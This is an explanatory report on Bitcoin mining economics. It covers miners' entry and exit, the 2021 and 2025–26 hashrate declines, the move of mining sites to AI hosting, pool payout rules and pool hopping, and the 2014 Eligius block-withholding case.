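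A firm can lose money overall even when every one of its machines earns more than its electricity costs. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025) put the median total cost of listed miners at about $44.80 per PH/s per day, when hashprice had fallen below $35. That total includes overheads and interest, which a firm owes whether or not its machines run, so switching off such a machine would only increase the loss.

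### Why owners neither buy nor quit

A miner can recover little of what a machine cost, so an owner needs much less revenue to keep a machine running than a newcomer needs to buy one. When revenue is between those two levels, miners neither enter nor leave.

At the end of 2025, owners of the newest mining machines had good reason to keep them on, but few people had a reason to buy more. An S21 XP using electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour earned more than twice what that electricity cost. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) estimated that the newest equipment would take more than 1,000 days to pay for itself, while the next halving of the subsidy was about 850 days away.

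Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, worked out how high revenue must be before miners buy. In their model, anyone can enter, the value of the block reward moves up and down at random, and hardware gets steadily cheaper. Let *K* be the lifetime cost of a unit of hashrate, meaning its purchase price plus the present value of its electricity. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, *a* the yearly rate at which hardware improves and σ² the variance of the reward's yearly growth. In the simplest case, where miners expect the reward to grow at the rate *r*, they buy only when:

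yearly revenue per unit of hashrate = (*r* + *a* + σ²/2) × *K*

Prat and Walter set *r* at 0.1 and estimated *a* at 0.76 and σ² at 0.54 for October 2014 to March 2017. With these values, miners wait to buy a machine until a year's revenue reaches 113% of its lifetime cost. Without volatility the threshold would be 86%, which is still high because a machine's income shrinks quickly as better machines appear. Using their estimate of the reward's actual growth in those years lowers the 113% threshold to 106%.

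Volatility raises the threshold because miners bear losses in full but keep only part of the gains, so they need a higher starting income to compensate. When the price of bitcoin rises, newcomers buy machines and the higher difficulty takes away most of the gain. When the price falls, the machines already bought stay, and their owners bear the whole loss.

Prat and Walter's model tracked hashrate closely over two and a half years, although they fitted only two of its parameters to the data. It was least accurate around the halving of July 2016, which its miners do not foresee. The model assumes that nobody ever turns a machine off, so its hashrate can never fall, and it explains the delay in entry but not the fall in 2026. The miners in *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* also adjust without switching off. When there are too many machines, they stop buying until technical progress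 has reduced the relative power of the existing ones enough to make buying profitable again.

Some miners reduce the uncertainty by selling their revenue in advance. In July 2025, buyers would pay $55.57 per PH/s per day for November's revenue, which averaged $39.82. Luxor runs a market in such contracts, and Harper and Farahani present them as a way to save older machines from shutdown. The contracts can keep a firm solvent, but if they settle in cash, the payment is the same whether or not the machines run, so they don't make it worthwhile to run an S19K Pro that loses a dollar a day.

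### Waiting for someone else to quit

When miners leave, the next adjustment lowers the difficulty and those who stay earn more. If a fraction *q* of the hashrate goes, and difficulty and price were otherwise steady:

new hashprice = old hashprice ÷ (1 − *q*)

If a fifth of the network leaves, the remaining miners earn 25% more. For the S19K Pro to cover its electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, hashprice would have to rise from $19.04 to $27.60, which would require 31% of the network to leave. The difficulty cut expected after 6 December was only 6.59%, which would raise hashprice to about $20.40 if the bitcoin price didn't change. The S19K Pro would still run at a loss, but the S21 XP's daily surplus would rise by nearly half, from 77 cents to $1.13.

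Difficulty also takes longer to fall when miners leave, because the remaining machines need more time to find the 2,016 blocks between adjustments. If a fifth of the hashrate leaves just after an adjustment, the next one comes after 17.5 days instead of 14, and until then the miners who stayed earn nothing extra.

Every struggling miner would therefore like the others to leave first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each player pays to stay in and the one who holds out longest wins. Suppose two mining firms each own a quarter of the hashrate. Per PH/s per day, each pays $20 for electricity and $8 for its site and loans, and can escape the $8 only by closing for good. At a hashprice of $24, a firm that stays open covers its electricity and half of its other costs, so it loses $4. If one firm closes, hashprice rises to $32 and the other makes a profit of $4.

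| | Second firm stays | Second firm closes |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm stays** | −4, −4 | 4, 0 |
| **First firm closes** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

Neither firm has a dominant strategy, because each does best to stay if the other closes and to close if the other stays. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the dark street where each household would rather a neighbour bought the first lamp. When a firm closes, the miners with the other half of the hashrate also gain $8 per PH/s at no cost to themselves.

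If the firms decide again every day and the survivor can expect 100 profitable days, worth $400, there is an equilibrium in which each firm closes with a probability of 1% a day. This leaves the other indifferent between paying $4 to stay open another day and closing. The contest lasts about 50 days on average, and the firms' combined losses average $400, as much as the survivor can expect to earn.

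Real mining differs from this game in ways that mostly shorten the wait. A miner can switch off unprofitable machines without closing the firm or losing its place in the network, and turn them on again after the adjustment, when hashprice is higher for everybody. While it waits, the firm still pays for the site, the staff and the debt. Savings also matter. According to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), listed miners sold more than 32,000 bitcoins in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, although part of that money went into new lines of business.

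Most miners are also too small for rivals to gain much by waiting for them to close. If a firm with 0.1% of the hashrate closes, its rivals earn 0.1% more. If two firms know which of them has higher costs, the higher-cost firm has little reason to begin a contest it will lose. A long standoff is most likely between large firms with similar costs, or between firms that don't know each other's costs.

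### When China made miners quit

In May and June 2021, when China hosted a little under half of the world's hashrate, its authorities began closing mining farms. Difficulty fell 45%, from about 25.0 trillion in mid-May to 13.7 trillion in mid-July. A single adjustment on 3 July cut it by 27.9%, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history, after the previous 2,016 blocks had taken more than 19 days.

By the formula above, a miner outside China who changed nothing earned about 1.8 times as many bitcoins per day in mid-July as in mid-May. The price of a bitcoin dropped in the same weeks, so the gain in dollars was much smaller. Still, the remaining miners gained without having to outlast their competitors. The closures also did not depend on costs, since some of the closed farms ran on very cheap hydropower in the rainy season.

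VanEck calls the fall that began in November 2025 the longest and deepest sustained decline of the industrial mining era. It was longer than the 2021 fall but much shallower, since difficulty fell by only about 20% between October 2025 and June 2026. Difficulty took 253 days to pass its old peak after the Chinese ban, but it had still not passed its October 2025 peak by 7 November 2026, 374 days later, and the price has fallen a good deal since.

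The difference makes sense given why the miners left. In 2021 mining elsewhere became more profitable, so the displaced machines were worth shipping abroad and plugging in again. In 2026 the machines stood idle because mining paid too little, and each one that came back made mining less profitable. The ban also did not end mining in China permanently. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that the country had 12.2% of the world's hashrate in mid-2026, behind only the United States and Russia.

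### Which miners left first

If miners follow the rule for switching off, the machines with the highest power cost per guess should shut down first. Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this well.

Hashrate Index had projected that about 8% of the hashrate would drop out if bitcoin fell from $125,000 to $92,500. The price ended November 2025 at about $91,000, and hashrate had fallen about 9% since early October. Harper and Farahani also calculated what a megawatt-hour of electricity earned in different machines that month.

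| Efficiency of the machines | Mining revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Under 19 J/TH | $98 |
| 19 to 25 J/TH | $75 |
| 25 to 38 J/TH | $52 |

The last figure was close to their estimate of the average price miners pay for power, so they concluded that owners of these machines had very likely turned some of them off. They inferred this from prices, since nobody has a register of which machines are running.

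Philpot estimates that the world's hashrate fell from about 1,004 to 940 EH/s between March and June 2026. The United States lost 30 EH/s, nearly half of the total decline, though it had little more than a third of the hashrate. Kazakhstan lost a sixth of its hashrate. Paraguay gained 1 EH/s and Ethiopia stayed at about 23 EH/s; both have cheap hydropower. Over the whole year, hashrate grew by 26% in Paraguay, 35% in Ethiopia and 60% in Laos.

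This is the pattern one would expect if cost decided who switched off, but other causes also played a part. Kazakhstan rations electricity to miners and has cracked down on illegal ones. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February damaged its energy supply. Ethiopia's growth has ended partly because the government stopped issuing permits. Oman, where the state has backed mining, lost 13% of its hashrate in a quarter. In the United States, some owners turned machines off because they had found a better use for the power.

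The autumn recovery is perhaps the best evidence that most of the missing machines had only been switched off. Bitcoin rose from the low $60,000s in mid-2026 to about $81,000 by the end of October, and hashrate rose by 13% over roughly the same months. New, efficient machines account for some of that increase, but new purchases alone probably could not have produced it so quickly when hashprice was still in the 30s.

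### Sites that moved to AI

Mining sites have working connections to large supplies of electricity, which AI companies badly want. At a hashprice of $19.04, an S21 XP earns about $59 per megawatt-hour, which leaves $9 after power at 5 cents per kWh. If a tenant will pay more than $9 above the cost of power for the same megawatt-hour, the owner does better to remove the machine, even though it still makes money.

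Listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other heavy computing, by Philpot's count. According to VanEck, the leases typically run for 10 to 15 years. Core Scientific expects to be almost entirely an AI infrastructure company by early 2027, and TeraWulf has told investors that it will leave Bitcoin mining by the next halving, around April 2028. Cipher Digital plans to stop mining by the end of July 2027. Until then it is keeping one mine, in Odessa, Texas, where a fixed-price contract gives it cheap power.

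In the game between the two firms, a lease raises the payoff from closing. If that payoff rises from 0 to 5, closing beats staying whatever the other firm does. The firm with the lease then quits at once, and may end up better off than the one that stays. The miners who remain also benefit. VanEck compiled the hashrate of the eleven largest listed miners in the United States from their filings for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Six of them cut their hashrate by a combined 25.7 EH/s, led by Keel and IREN. But Riot, Bitdeer and MARA added 18.9 EH/s between them, so the group's total fell by only 6.8 EH/s, or 2%.

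VanEck nonetheless names the move to AI, not weak mining income, as the immediate cause of the fall in hashrate. Philpot gives low mining income as the main cause and treats AI as a slower, additional change. Philpot's explanation fits the figures better. The 30-day average fell by 146 EH/s between November 2025 and mid-May 2026, more than five times the combined cuts of those six companies in the first quarter. Most of the hashrate had also come back by October, which would not have happened if long AI leases had caused the fall. AI may still matter more in the years ahead, because a site under a 15-year lease will not return to mining when the price of bitcoin recovers. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, says the bigger unknown is how much capacity will leave for good.

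It is less clear who ends up with the old machines. They are worth most to operators with very cheap power, who could be small or large. VanEck expects governments with surplus hydropower or gas to be the natural buyers, but it bases this on their costs and long time horizons, not on sales records. The evidence so far is mixed. Venezuela's hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, and most of its mining is state-run, but the increase may have come from better use of machines it already had. Bhutan, an early state miner that used surplus hydropower, has shown no significant new mining income for over a year. Small private buyers are even harder to trace, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that they have taken over the listed companies' machines.

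### Switching to another coin

A miner who switches off while difficulty is high gives up revenue until difficulty falls. For a few months in 2017, many miners could avoid this by mining another currency instead. In August of that year, a dispute over how many transactions a block should hold split Bitcoin into two currencies, Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. Both used the same kind of proof of work, so one machine could mine either, and miners in the pools ViaBTC and BTC.com could switch with one click.

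*Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studies fickle mining, in which miners move from Bitcoin to Bitcoin Cash when Bitcoin Cash's difficulty drops and go back when it rises. An example shows who loses from this. Suppose a bitcoin is worth ten times as much as a unit of Bitcoin Cash, both currencies pay the same number of coins per block, and there are 100 units of hashrate. Of these, 80 always mine Bitcoin, 5 always mine Bitcoin Cash and 15 switch. Bitcoin's difficulty barely moves, so assume it stays at the level suited to 90 units.

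| | Easy period for Bitcoin Cash | Hard period for Bitcoin Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Hashrate its difficulty suits | 5 | 20 |
| Hashrate mining it | 20 | 5 |
| Time to find 2,016 blocks | 3.5 days | 56 days |
| Revenue per unit of hashrate (Bitcoin = 1) | 1.8 | 0.45 |

In the easy period, the switchers arrive and find three quarters of the blocks. Blocks then come four times too fast, so the next adjustment quadruples the difficulty and the switchers leave. The five loyal units spend the next eight weeks earning less than half of what they could earn mining Bitcoin. The difficulty comes down only because the loyal miners keep finding blocks during this slow period, so the switchers are free riding on them when they return.

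Bitcoin Cash had an emergency rule that lowered the difficulty early if blocks were very slow. The rule shortened the wait for the loyal miners, but it also made the next period of low difficulty start sooner. The records of the two pools between 29 September and 6 October 2017 show hashrate moving to Bitcoin Cash in waves, and in each wave miners found 2,016 of its blocks within three days. The Bitcoin Cash chain got thousands of blocks ahead of Bitcoin's, which brought its next halving closer.

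Kwon and colleagues then modelled the choice as a game in which each miner can stay with Bitcoin, stay with Bitcoin Cash or switch between them. They found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both currencies have miners who stay through hard periods. In the other, the only miners who stay with the less valuable currency are those who support it for reasons other than profit, such as Bitmain in the case of Bitcoin Cash. Events up to November 2017 resembled the second kind. At one point Bitcoin Cash had only five miners, and two of them held about 70% of its hashrate, enough to rewrite recent payments if they acted together.

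On 13 November 2017 Bitcoin Cash began to adjust its difficulty after every block, based on the previous 144 blocks. A sudden influx of machines now raised the difficulty within hours instead of days, so miners earned less from each temporary switch to Bitcoin Cash. Some miners at ViaBTC were still switching in early December, but the two currencies came close to coexisting stably.

Under the new rule, miners still had an incentive to switch between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, and software can do this automatically whenever the difficulty or the price makes the other currency more profitable. Kwon and colleagues calculated that, as of December 2018, the remaining loyal miners of Bitcoin Cash would leave if about 5% of the two currencies' combined hashrate switched in this way.

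## Joining a pool: from the first pool in 2010 to today's large operators

An Antminer S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses per second, which is 0.000027% of a network running at 1 ZH/s. An owner who mines alone can expect to find that fraction of the roughly 52,560 blocks in a year:

52,560 × 270 TH/s ÷ 1 ZH/s = 0.0142 blocks a year

That is about one block in 70 years. The chance of finding nothing in five years of nonstop mining is 93%. Each guess is independent of the ones before, so an owner who has found nothing in ten years must still expect to wait another 70.

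On average, though, the lone owner earns as much as a pool member does before fees. In both cases the machine brings in 0.0142 × 3.125, or 0.044 bitcoins a year in subsidy, and only the timing differs. If a miner expects to find λ blocks in some period, the actual number has a standard deviation of √λ, so the miner's income typically strays from the average by a fraction 1/√λ. A pool member receives a small part of every block the pool finds, so for the member λ is the number of blocks the whole pool expects to find.

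| How the machine mines | Blocks a month that pay it, on average | Typical deviation of a month's income |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.0012 | 2,900% |
| In a pool with 1% of hashrate | 43 | 15% |
| In a pool with 10% | 432 | 4.8% |
| In a pool with 30% | 1,296 | 2.8% |

Meni Rosenfeld's *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* shows that joining a pool cuts the variance of a miner's income to *q* times its solo level, where *q* is the miner's fraction of the pool's hashrate. Small miners therefore gain most. Even a miner with 0.1% of the network, or about 3,700 of these machines, would wait roughly a week for each block when mining alone, as Roughgarden and Shikhelman note.

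The first pool opened in November 2010 under the online name of its founder, Slush. Rosenfeld calculated that, a year later, a dedicated mining computer making a billion guesses per second needed about three months to find a block alone.

### How a pool measures work

Almost every pool has a manager who runs it from a central server:

1. The manager gathers pending transactions into a block whose reward goes to the pool, and gives each member a slightly different version so that no two members repeat the same guesses.
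2. The manager sets a second target for each member, much easier than the network's. A guess that meets it is a partial proof.
3. The member's machine sends in every partial proof it finds.
4. The manager checks each one with a single hash and credits the member.
5. Now and then a partial proof also meets the network's target. This full proof makes the block valid, and the manager publishes it.
6. The manager collects the reward, keeps a fee and pays the members.

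Partial proofs are a reliable measure of work because a machine cannot search for them without also searching for full proofs. A member cannot steal a full proof, because the hashed data includes the pool's address, and changing the address gives a different hash that is almost certainly invalid. However, a member can discard a full proof, which miners call block withholding.

The manager chooses how hard partial proofs should be. At the easiest setting Rosenfeld describes, one guess in 4.3 billion succeeds, and an S21 XP would send about 63,000 partial proofs per second. At a setting a million times harder, it would send one every 16 seconds. Harder partial proofs reduce traffic but make each member's count depend more on luck.

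The manager must also fix the difficulty of partial proofs before the work starts. Suppose members could choose afterwards whether to submit a result as an ordinary partial proof worth 1 or as one twice as hard worth 2. Half of all ordinary partial proofs also meet the harder target, so members would collect an average of 1.5 for work worth 1.

### Pool hopping

The simplest way to divide the rewards is the proportional rule. A round runs from one of the pool's blocks to the next, and at the end the manager splits the reward, minus the fee, in proportion to the number of partial proofs each member submitted during the round.

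Suppose a block pays 1,000 and each partial proof has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a full proof. A partial proof is worth 1 on average. If the round ends after 500 of them, each pays 2, and if it ends after 2,000, each pays 0.50. Nobody knows how long a round will last, but members can often see how many partial proofs the pool has already received. Once 2,000 are in, any new one will earn less than 0.50, and the pool will still need another 1,000 on average to find a block, just as it did at the start.

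Let *x* be the number of partial proofs already in, divided by the average number per block. If the round finally ends at length *y*, measured the same way, a partial proof earns 1/*y* of its fair value. The average over all possible endings is:

value of a new partial proof = ∫ from *x* to ∞ of (*e*^(*x* − *y*) ÷ *y*) d*y*

| Partial proofs already in, as a fraction of the average round | Value of a new one (fair value = 1) |
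|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 |
| 20% | 1.49 |
| 43.5% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 200% | 0.36 |

The value falls below 1 when the round reaches 43.48% of its average length, according to Rosenfeld's appendix. A miner can therefore profit by pool hopping, which means joining when a round begins, leaving at this threshold, and mining alone or in a fairer pool until the next round. With perfect timing, the hopper spends about 35% of the time in the pool and earns 80% more than normal while there, which raises its total income to 128% of the normal level. A hopper who always joins whichever of ten proportional pools has the youngest round earns 256% of the normal level.

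Hoppers' gains come out of the pay of members who stay. In the worst case, there are so many hoppers that they immediately submit 43.5% of the partial proofs each round is expected to take, then leave. In a round expected to take 1,000, they submit 435. If the loyal members then submit 1,000 before the block is found, they get 1,000/1,435 of the reward, or about 70%, and their share is smaller in shorter rounds. On average they earn 56.5% of their fair pay. Their position is much like that of the loyal Bitcoin Cash miners in 2017, whose work through the hard periods let others return when mining was easy.

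If everyone hopped, no one would mine in a proportional pool once its round passed 43.5%, so every such pool would stall there. By late 2011 a program called bithopper had automated the practice, and Rosenfeld cites many reports from miners who profited from it. Some managers responded by delaying announcements of the blocks their pools had found, which also made it harder for honest members to check the managers' accounts.

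### Rules that remove the incentive

Slush's pool tried to stop hopping by giving partial proofs a weight that grew exponentially with the time since the round began, so early proofs soon counted for little. This helped, but the start of a round remained somewhat more profitable than the rest.

Rosenfeld proved that no adjustment of this kind can work fully if the manager divides a fixed reward at the end of each round among that round's partial proofs. In the example, the first partial proof has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the round and, as the only one, receiving the whole 1,000. That chance is already worth 1, the proof's full fair value, so a fair rule must pay it nothing if the round continues. The same then applies to the second partial proof and each one after it, so only the last earns anything, and members might as well mine alone.

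A rule that prevents hopping therefore has to do without either rounds or the fixed reward. Pay-per-last-N-shares (a "share" is the miners' word for a partial proof) has no rounds. Whenever the pool finds a block, the manager divides the reward equally among the last *N* partial proofs, even if some of them came before the previous block. A partial proof's earnings depend only on blocks found after it, and these are equally likely at any moment, so joining early brings no advantage. If *N* equals the average number of partial proofs per block, 37% of partial proofs earn nothing, 37% earn one payment and the rest earn two or more. A larger *N* makes earnings more even, but members wait longer for their money.

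The simple version still lets members gain from changes in difficulty, because it pays for work done now out of blocks found later. A partial proof submitted just before the difficulty rose on 27 November 2026 would have earned about 7% less than its fair value, so a hopper would have left shortly before. The manager can prevent this by recording how much each partial proof was worth at the time. *RPPLNS* (2021) reaches a similar result by adding randomness to the rule. A miner's expected reward is the same no matter how it divides its time between two such pools.

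Pay-per-share gives up the fixed reward. The manager buys each partial proof immediately, for its average value less the fee, and keeps every block the pool finds. At the late-November difficulty, a partial proof from the S21 XP at the harder setting above was worth 2.15 hundred-millionths of a bitcoin. The machine would send in about 5,430 of them a day, worth 0.000117 bitcoins in total.

Full pay-per-share adds average transaction fees to the price a pool pays for each share. In late November this raised the price by only 0.61%, according to BTC Mining Markets.

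| Rule | What a partial proof earns | Who bears bad luck | Does hopping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | An equal part of the reward for its round | Members | Yes |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares | 1/*N* of each block found soon after it | Members | Only around difficulty changes, in the simple version |
| Pay-per-share | A fixed price, from the subsidy | Manager | No |
| Full pay-per-share | A fixed price, from the subsidy and average fees | Manager | No |

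### What it costs to insure the members

Under pay-per-share, the manager profits when the pool is lucky and loses when it is not, and can go bankrupt in a long unlucky stretch. Let *B* be the block reward, *f* the fee as a fraction and δ the chance of ever going bankrupt that the manager will accept. Rosenfeld's formula for the savings this requires is:

reserve = *B* × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2*f*)

With a reward of 3.125 bitcoins, a 4% fee and a one-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy, the manager needs a reserve of about 270 bitcoins, or $16 million at the late-November price of $60,000. With a 1% fee, the manager needs about 1,080 bitcoins. The formula assumes that members never withhold blocks and that the pool loses none to competing miners, so a careful manager would hold more. *Blockchain mining in pools* (2021) studies this trade-off between the manager's profit and the risk of ruin in more detail.

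These costs are probably one reason fees vary so much. Compass Mining (2026), a firm that sells mining services, announced in April that its customers would pay 1% at SpiderPool, whose standard fee for full pay-per-share is 4%. Compass negotiated the discount by bringing together many small miners' machines.

Some pool designers tried to offer the steady pay of pay-per-share without the reserve. Under shared maximum pay-per-share, the manager pays the fixed price while the pool has money and owes the rest when it does not. Good and bad luck balance out only in the long run, and the debt is certain to exceed any given level eventually. Members then wait longer for their pay, some leave, blocks come more slowly and the wait grows. Those who leave last may never get their money. A hopper can avoid this by mining only while the pool is in credit.

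Under the reserve formula, the reserve does not depend on the pool's size, so a manager with 1% of the network's hashrate needs the same 270 bitcoins as one with 30%. At a 4% fee, the smaller pool earns 0.18 bitcoins a day, so its reserve equals 1,500 days of fees, compared with 50 days for the larger pool. Fixed-price payment thus favours large operators, even though it makes a member's income independent of the pool's size.

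The manager of a small pool can reduce the problem by buying members' partial proofs at a fixed price and selling them to a bigger pool, whose steadier income covers most of the risk. The small pool looks independent to its members, but the bigger pool builds the block.

### Safer income and a larger network

Pools reduce miners' risk, which leads them to buy more machines. Suppose many small miners compete for a reward of 100 a day, and a unit of hashrate costs 1 a day to run. Mining alone is so uncertain that they value an average income of 1 at only 0.60, so they add machines until each unit earns 1.67 on average, which happens at 60 units. If pools remove the uncertainty, miners keep adding machines until each unit earns 1, at 100 units. The network then uses two thirds more power, and the 40 a day that compensated miners for risk is spent on machines and electricity.

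Cong, He and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, model this logic in full and conclude that pools escalate the hardware race and significantly increase energy use. Joining makes sense for each miner, but when all of them join, competition uses up much of the benefit. Users still get a network that is more expensive to attack.

Their model also predicts that large pools do not keep growing at the expense of small ones. When a pool cuts its fee, it draws in some machines that would otherwise not run, which raises total hashrate and lowers what every miner earns. A large pool bears more of that loss, as a large miner does when it adds machines, so it charges a higher fee and grows more slowly relative to its size.

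Small pools survive in the model because miners can spread their machines across pools. A miner who puts three quarters of its machines in a pool with 30% of the hashrate and the rest in a pool with 10% receives income from 40% of all blocks, which is steadier than the income from either pool alone. *Diversification Across Mining Pools* (2019) offers a tool that calculates how to divide the machines according to how much a miner dislikes risk.

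*DECENT-BRM* (2024), by contrast, attributes the disproportionate growth of a few pools to the steadier pay they offer. The two accounts differ mainly on whether miners spread their machines across pools. A miner paid a fixed price has no reason to, since its pay is already steady. *Blockchain mining in pools* supports Cong and colleagues with data showing that larger pools charge higher fees. But published fees are a weak guide to what miners pay when a customer can get a fee of 1% instead of 4%.

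### Pool sizes and the end of Binance Pool

Current pool sizes offer little support for the slow-growth prediction. In 2019, *Diversification Across Mining Pools* counted four pools that together held over half of Bitcoin's hashrate. Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (2026), an AI-written explainer, reports that a small number of operators, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, still often coordinate more than half. Compass Mining describes SpiderPool as the fifth-largest pool. Large pools have come and gone since 2019, but the hashrate has not spread out.

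Binance Pool, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened in April 2020, once had over 2% of the hashrate. Its hashrate fell from about 26 EH/s in December 2025 to 9.2 EH/s in October 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026). Binance disconnected the pool's miners on 10 November 2026. In the week before the closure, the pool found one of the network's roughly 925 blocks.

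The site warns that one week's block count is too random to measure a pool's size. But a pool with 9.2 EH/s would have found eight or nine blocks that week on average, and its chance of finding one or none was below 1%, so most of the pool's remaining members had probably already left.

The closure itself did not reduce Bitcoin's hashrate, because miners can point their machines at another pool without switching them off. 中财网 expects Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool to gain. The gain cannot be large, since 9.2 EH/s is less than 1% of the network. Even if everyone who had left since December 2025 had joined those three pools, their combined share would have risen by only two or three percentage points. But each small pool that closes leaves one fewer option for miners who want to spread their machines across pools.

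### Mining alone

Some miners stay out of pools. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counts 41 blocks by 28 November, 12 of them in November. Those 41 blocks earned about 129 bitcoins and were fewer than one in every thousand blocks mined over that period.

For home miners with a single small machine, mining alone is a lottery. A device that makes a trillion guesses per second has about a one-in-seven-million chance of finding a block on any given day, and would take 19,000 years on average to find one. The reward for a block was worth about $190,000 in late November. These miners pay to take a risk, whereas the models above assume that miners dislike it. They can leave the technical work to someone else by joining a solo pool, whose manager supplies the tasks and gives the whole reward, usually minus a fee, to the member who finds the block.

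Distrust is a more serious reason. A pool owes its members money until it pays them, and the longer it holds their money, the more they can lose. Poolin, one of the largest pools in 2019 and 2020, applied for bankruptcy protection in 2026, according to a July mining news round-up by the Chinese outlet 吴说 (2026). Pay-per-share is the easiest rule to check, because members know the price of each partial proof in advance. Under the other rules, they have to trust the manager's count of everyone else's work.

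### Who chooses what goes into a block

In an ordinary pool, the manager puts together the block that members work on, deciding which payments to include and which earlier block to build on. A member's machine receives only the data it needs for hashing, not the list of transactions, so its owner cannot easily tell what the block contains. *Consensus in the Age of Blockchains* (2017) warns that a malicious manager could censor transactions, and managers who together control most of the hashrate could reverse payments. Members can leave a manager who does this, but only if they notice it.

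One remedy is a pool without a manager. In P2Pool, the best-known attempt on Bitcoin, members keep a shared record of partial proofs, and each block pays them directly. *Securing Consensus from Long-Range Attacks through Collaboration* (2023) dates the last Bitcoin block from any decentralised pool to 2019. It attributes the failure of these pools to members who did not do their assigned tasks and could not be held to account. Without a manager who can refuse to pay such members, a pool needs another way to stop free riding. The proposed SmartPool would give this job to a program running on another network, Ethereum.

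A more drastic idea is to make pools impossible. *Consensus in the Age of Blockchains* describes proof-of-work puzzles that would let whoever finds a full proof keep the entire reward and leave no evidence of the theft. No manager would then pay strangers for partial proofs, and small miners would lose the steady income that brought them into pools.

Newer pool protocols let members choose transactions while the manager still handles payment. With Stratum V2, a member can run its own Bitcoin node, choose the transactions and propose the resulting block to the pool. The manager checks that the block pays the pool and then credits partial proofs as usual. DATUM, a protocol from the pool OCEAN, works similarly.

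Both protocols depend on managers allowing the option and members using it. A manager who pays full pay-per-share has reason to be wary, because a member who leaves out high-fee transactions still collects the average fee. Members who use the option have to run and maintain a node, which hardly changes their income. The protection against censorship benefits every user of the network, including miners who let their manager choose the transactions, so each member has reason to leave the extra work to others.

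## The attack on the Eligius pool in 2014: drawing pay and withholding blocks

A pool measures its members' work by their partial proofs, so a member who throws away every full proof still gets paid. On 13 June 2014 the operator of the pool Eligius, known on the BitcoinTalk forum as wizkid057, reported that someone had done this on a large scale. The operator estimated the honest members' loss at about 300 bitcoins. Eligius blocked 200 bitcoins of payouts to the attackers, who threatened to offer a 200-bitcoin bounty for hacking the pool. Courtois and Bahack (2014) recorded these details in an update to *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency*, first published that February.

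A block then paid 25 bitcoins, so a loss of 300 corresponds to 12 missing blocks. Eligius had about 10% of the network's hashrate around the start of 2014, enough to find some 430 blocks a month, with a standard deviation of about 21 from luck alone. A gap of 12 would hardly have been noticeable in the pool's total. It would have been noticeable in individual accounts if only a few were involved, because an honest miner who does enough work to find 12 blocks on average has a chance of *e*⁻¹², or about one in 160,000, of finding none.

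The operator probably caught the attackers this way. Eyal attributes the detection to an alert manager and an attacker who made little effort to hide. Courtois and Bahack note that withholding is very hard to detect unless someone mines large amounts under one address.

### Attack or accident

The withholding at Eligius may not have been deliberate. The case came up again in December 2015 on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, in a thread started by the developer Peter Todd (*We need to fix the block withholding attack*). Geir Harald Hansen, who ran the pool BitMinter, had heard that the miner wrote their own mining program and that the withholding was caused by a bug. The administrator of the Multipool service recalled that forum users had blamed faulty hardware. Todd remembered it the same way, but added that nobody could rule out an attack.

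Any of these causes would leave the same trace, a stream of partial proofs with no full ones. The bounty threat does not prove guilt either, since an innocent miner who had lost 200 bitcoins of pay would also have been furious. Courtois and Bahack believe that the attackers ran a profitable version of the attack, possibly the one in their paper. That version requires the attackers to mine honestly elsewhere at the same time, but Courtois and Bahack give no evidence that this happened. Eyal leaves open whether it was plain withholding or a more elaborate scheme.

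Other cases are even harder to judge. Courtois and Bahack cite a late 2013 forum post from the pool 50BTC about a suspected intermediary that relayed miners' work to the pool but removed the winning proofs. Todd wrote that operators with a large majority of Bitcoin's hashrate attended a 2015 workshop in Hong Kong, where pools called withholding a real problem and described threats to use it against them. He said he knew of other affected pools but had promised confidentiality, and that as far as he knew only Eligius had spoken publicly.

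Eyal concludes that such attacks are rare because few have been reported and members would notice their lower pay. But a pool that admits it was attacked may lose members to its rivals, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### Why a pool cannot tell who is attacking

A manager can calculate from the partial proofs how many full proofs to expect. Suppose a pool's honest members have 20% of the network's hashrate, and attackers with another 2.4% have joined it. The manager expects about 32 blocks a day and gets 29. After 24 days the pool is 84 blocks short of the 788 expected. The standard deviation of that total is √788, or 28, so the pool is three standard deviations short, which gives the manager good reason to suspect withholding. If the pool and the attackers were both a twentieth of the size, the same test would take 16 months.

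To find the culprit, the pool has to run the test on each account. An honest miner who does enough work to expect λ blocks finds none with probability *e*^(−λ). A member with a single Antminer S21 XP expects 0.0142 blocks a year, so 98.6% of such members find no block in a year even if they are honest.

A manager might wait to accuse an account until an honest miner would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding no blocks. That takes an expected λ = ln(1000), or about 6.9 blocks. By then the account has drawn pay for 6.9 blocks, or 21.6 bitcoins at the current subsidy, about $1.3 million at the late-November price. The amount doesn't depend on the account's size.

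Only the largest accounts are expected to find enough blocks for withholding to be detected quickly. Courtois and Bahack looked at BTC Guild, then one of the biggest pools, in January 2014. Its largest account should have found about 12.5 blocks every five days. It found 16 in one five-day period and 10 in the next, which cleared it of withholding. But the pool had some 27,000 active miners and found about 13,000 blocks a year, so the average member found less than one every two years.

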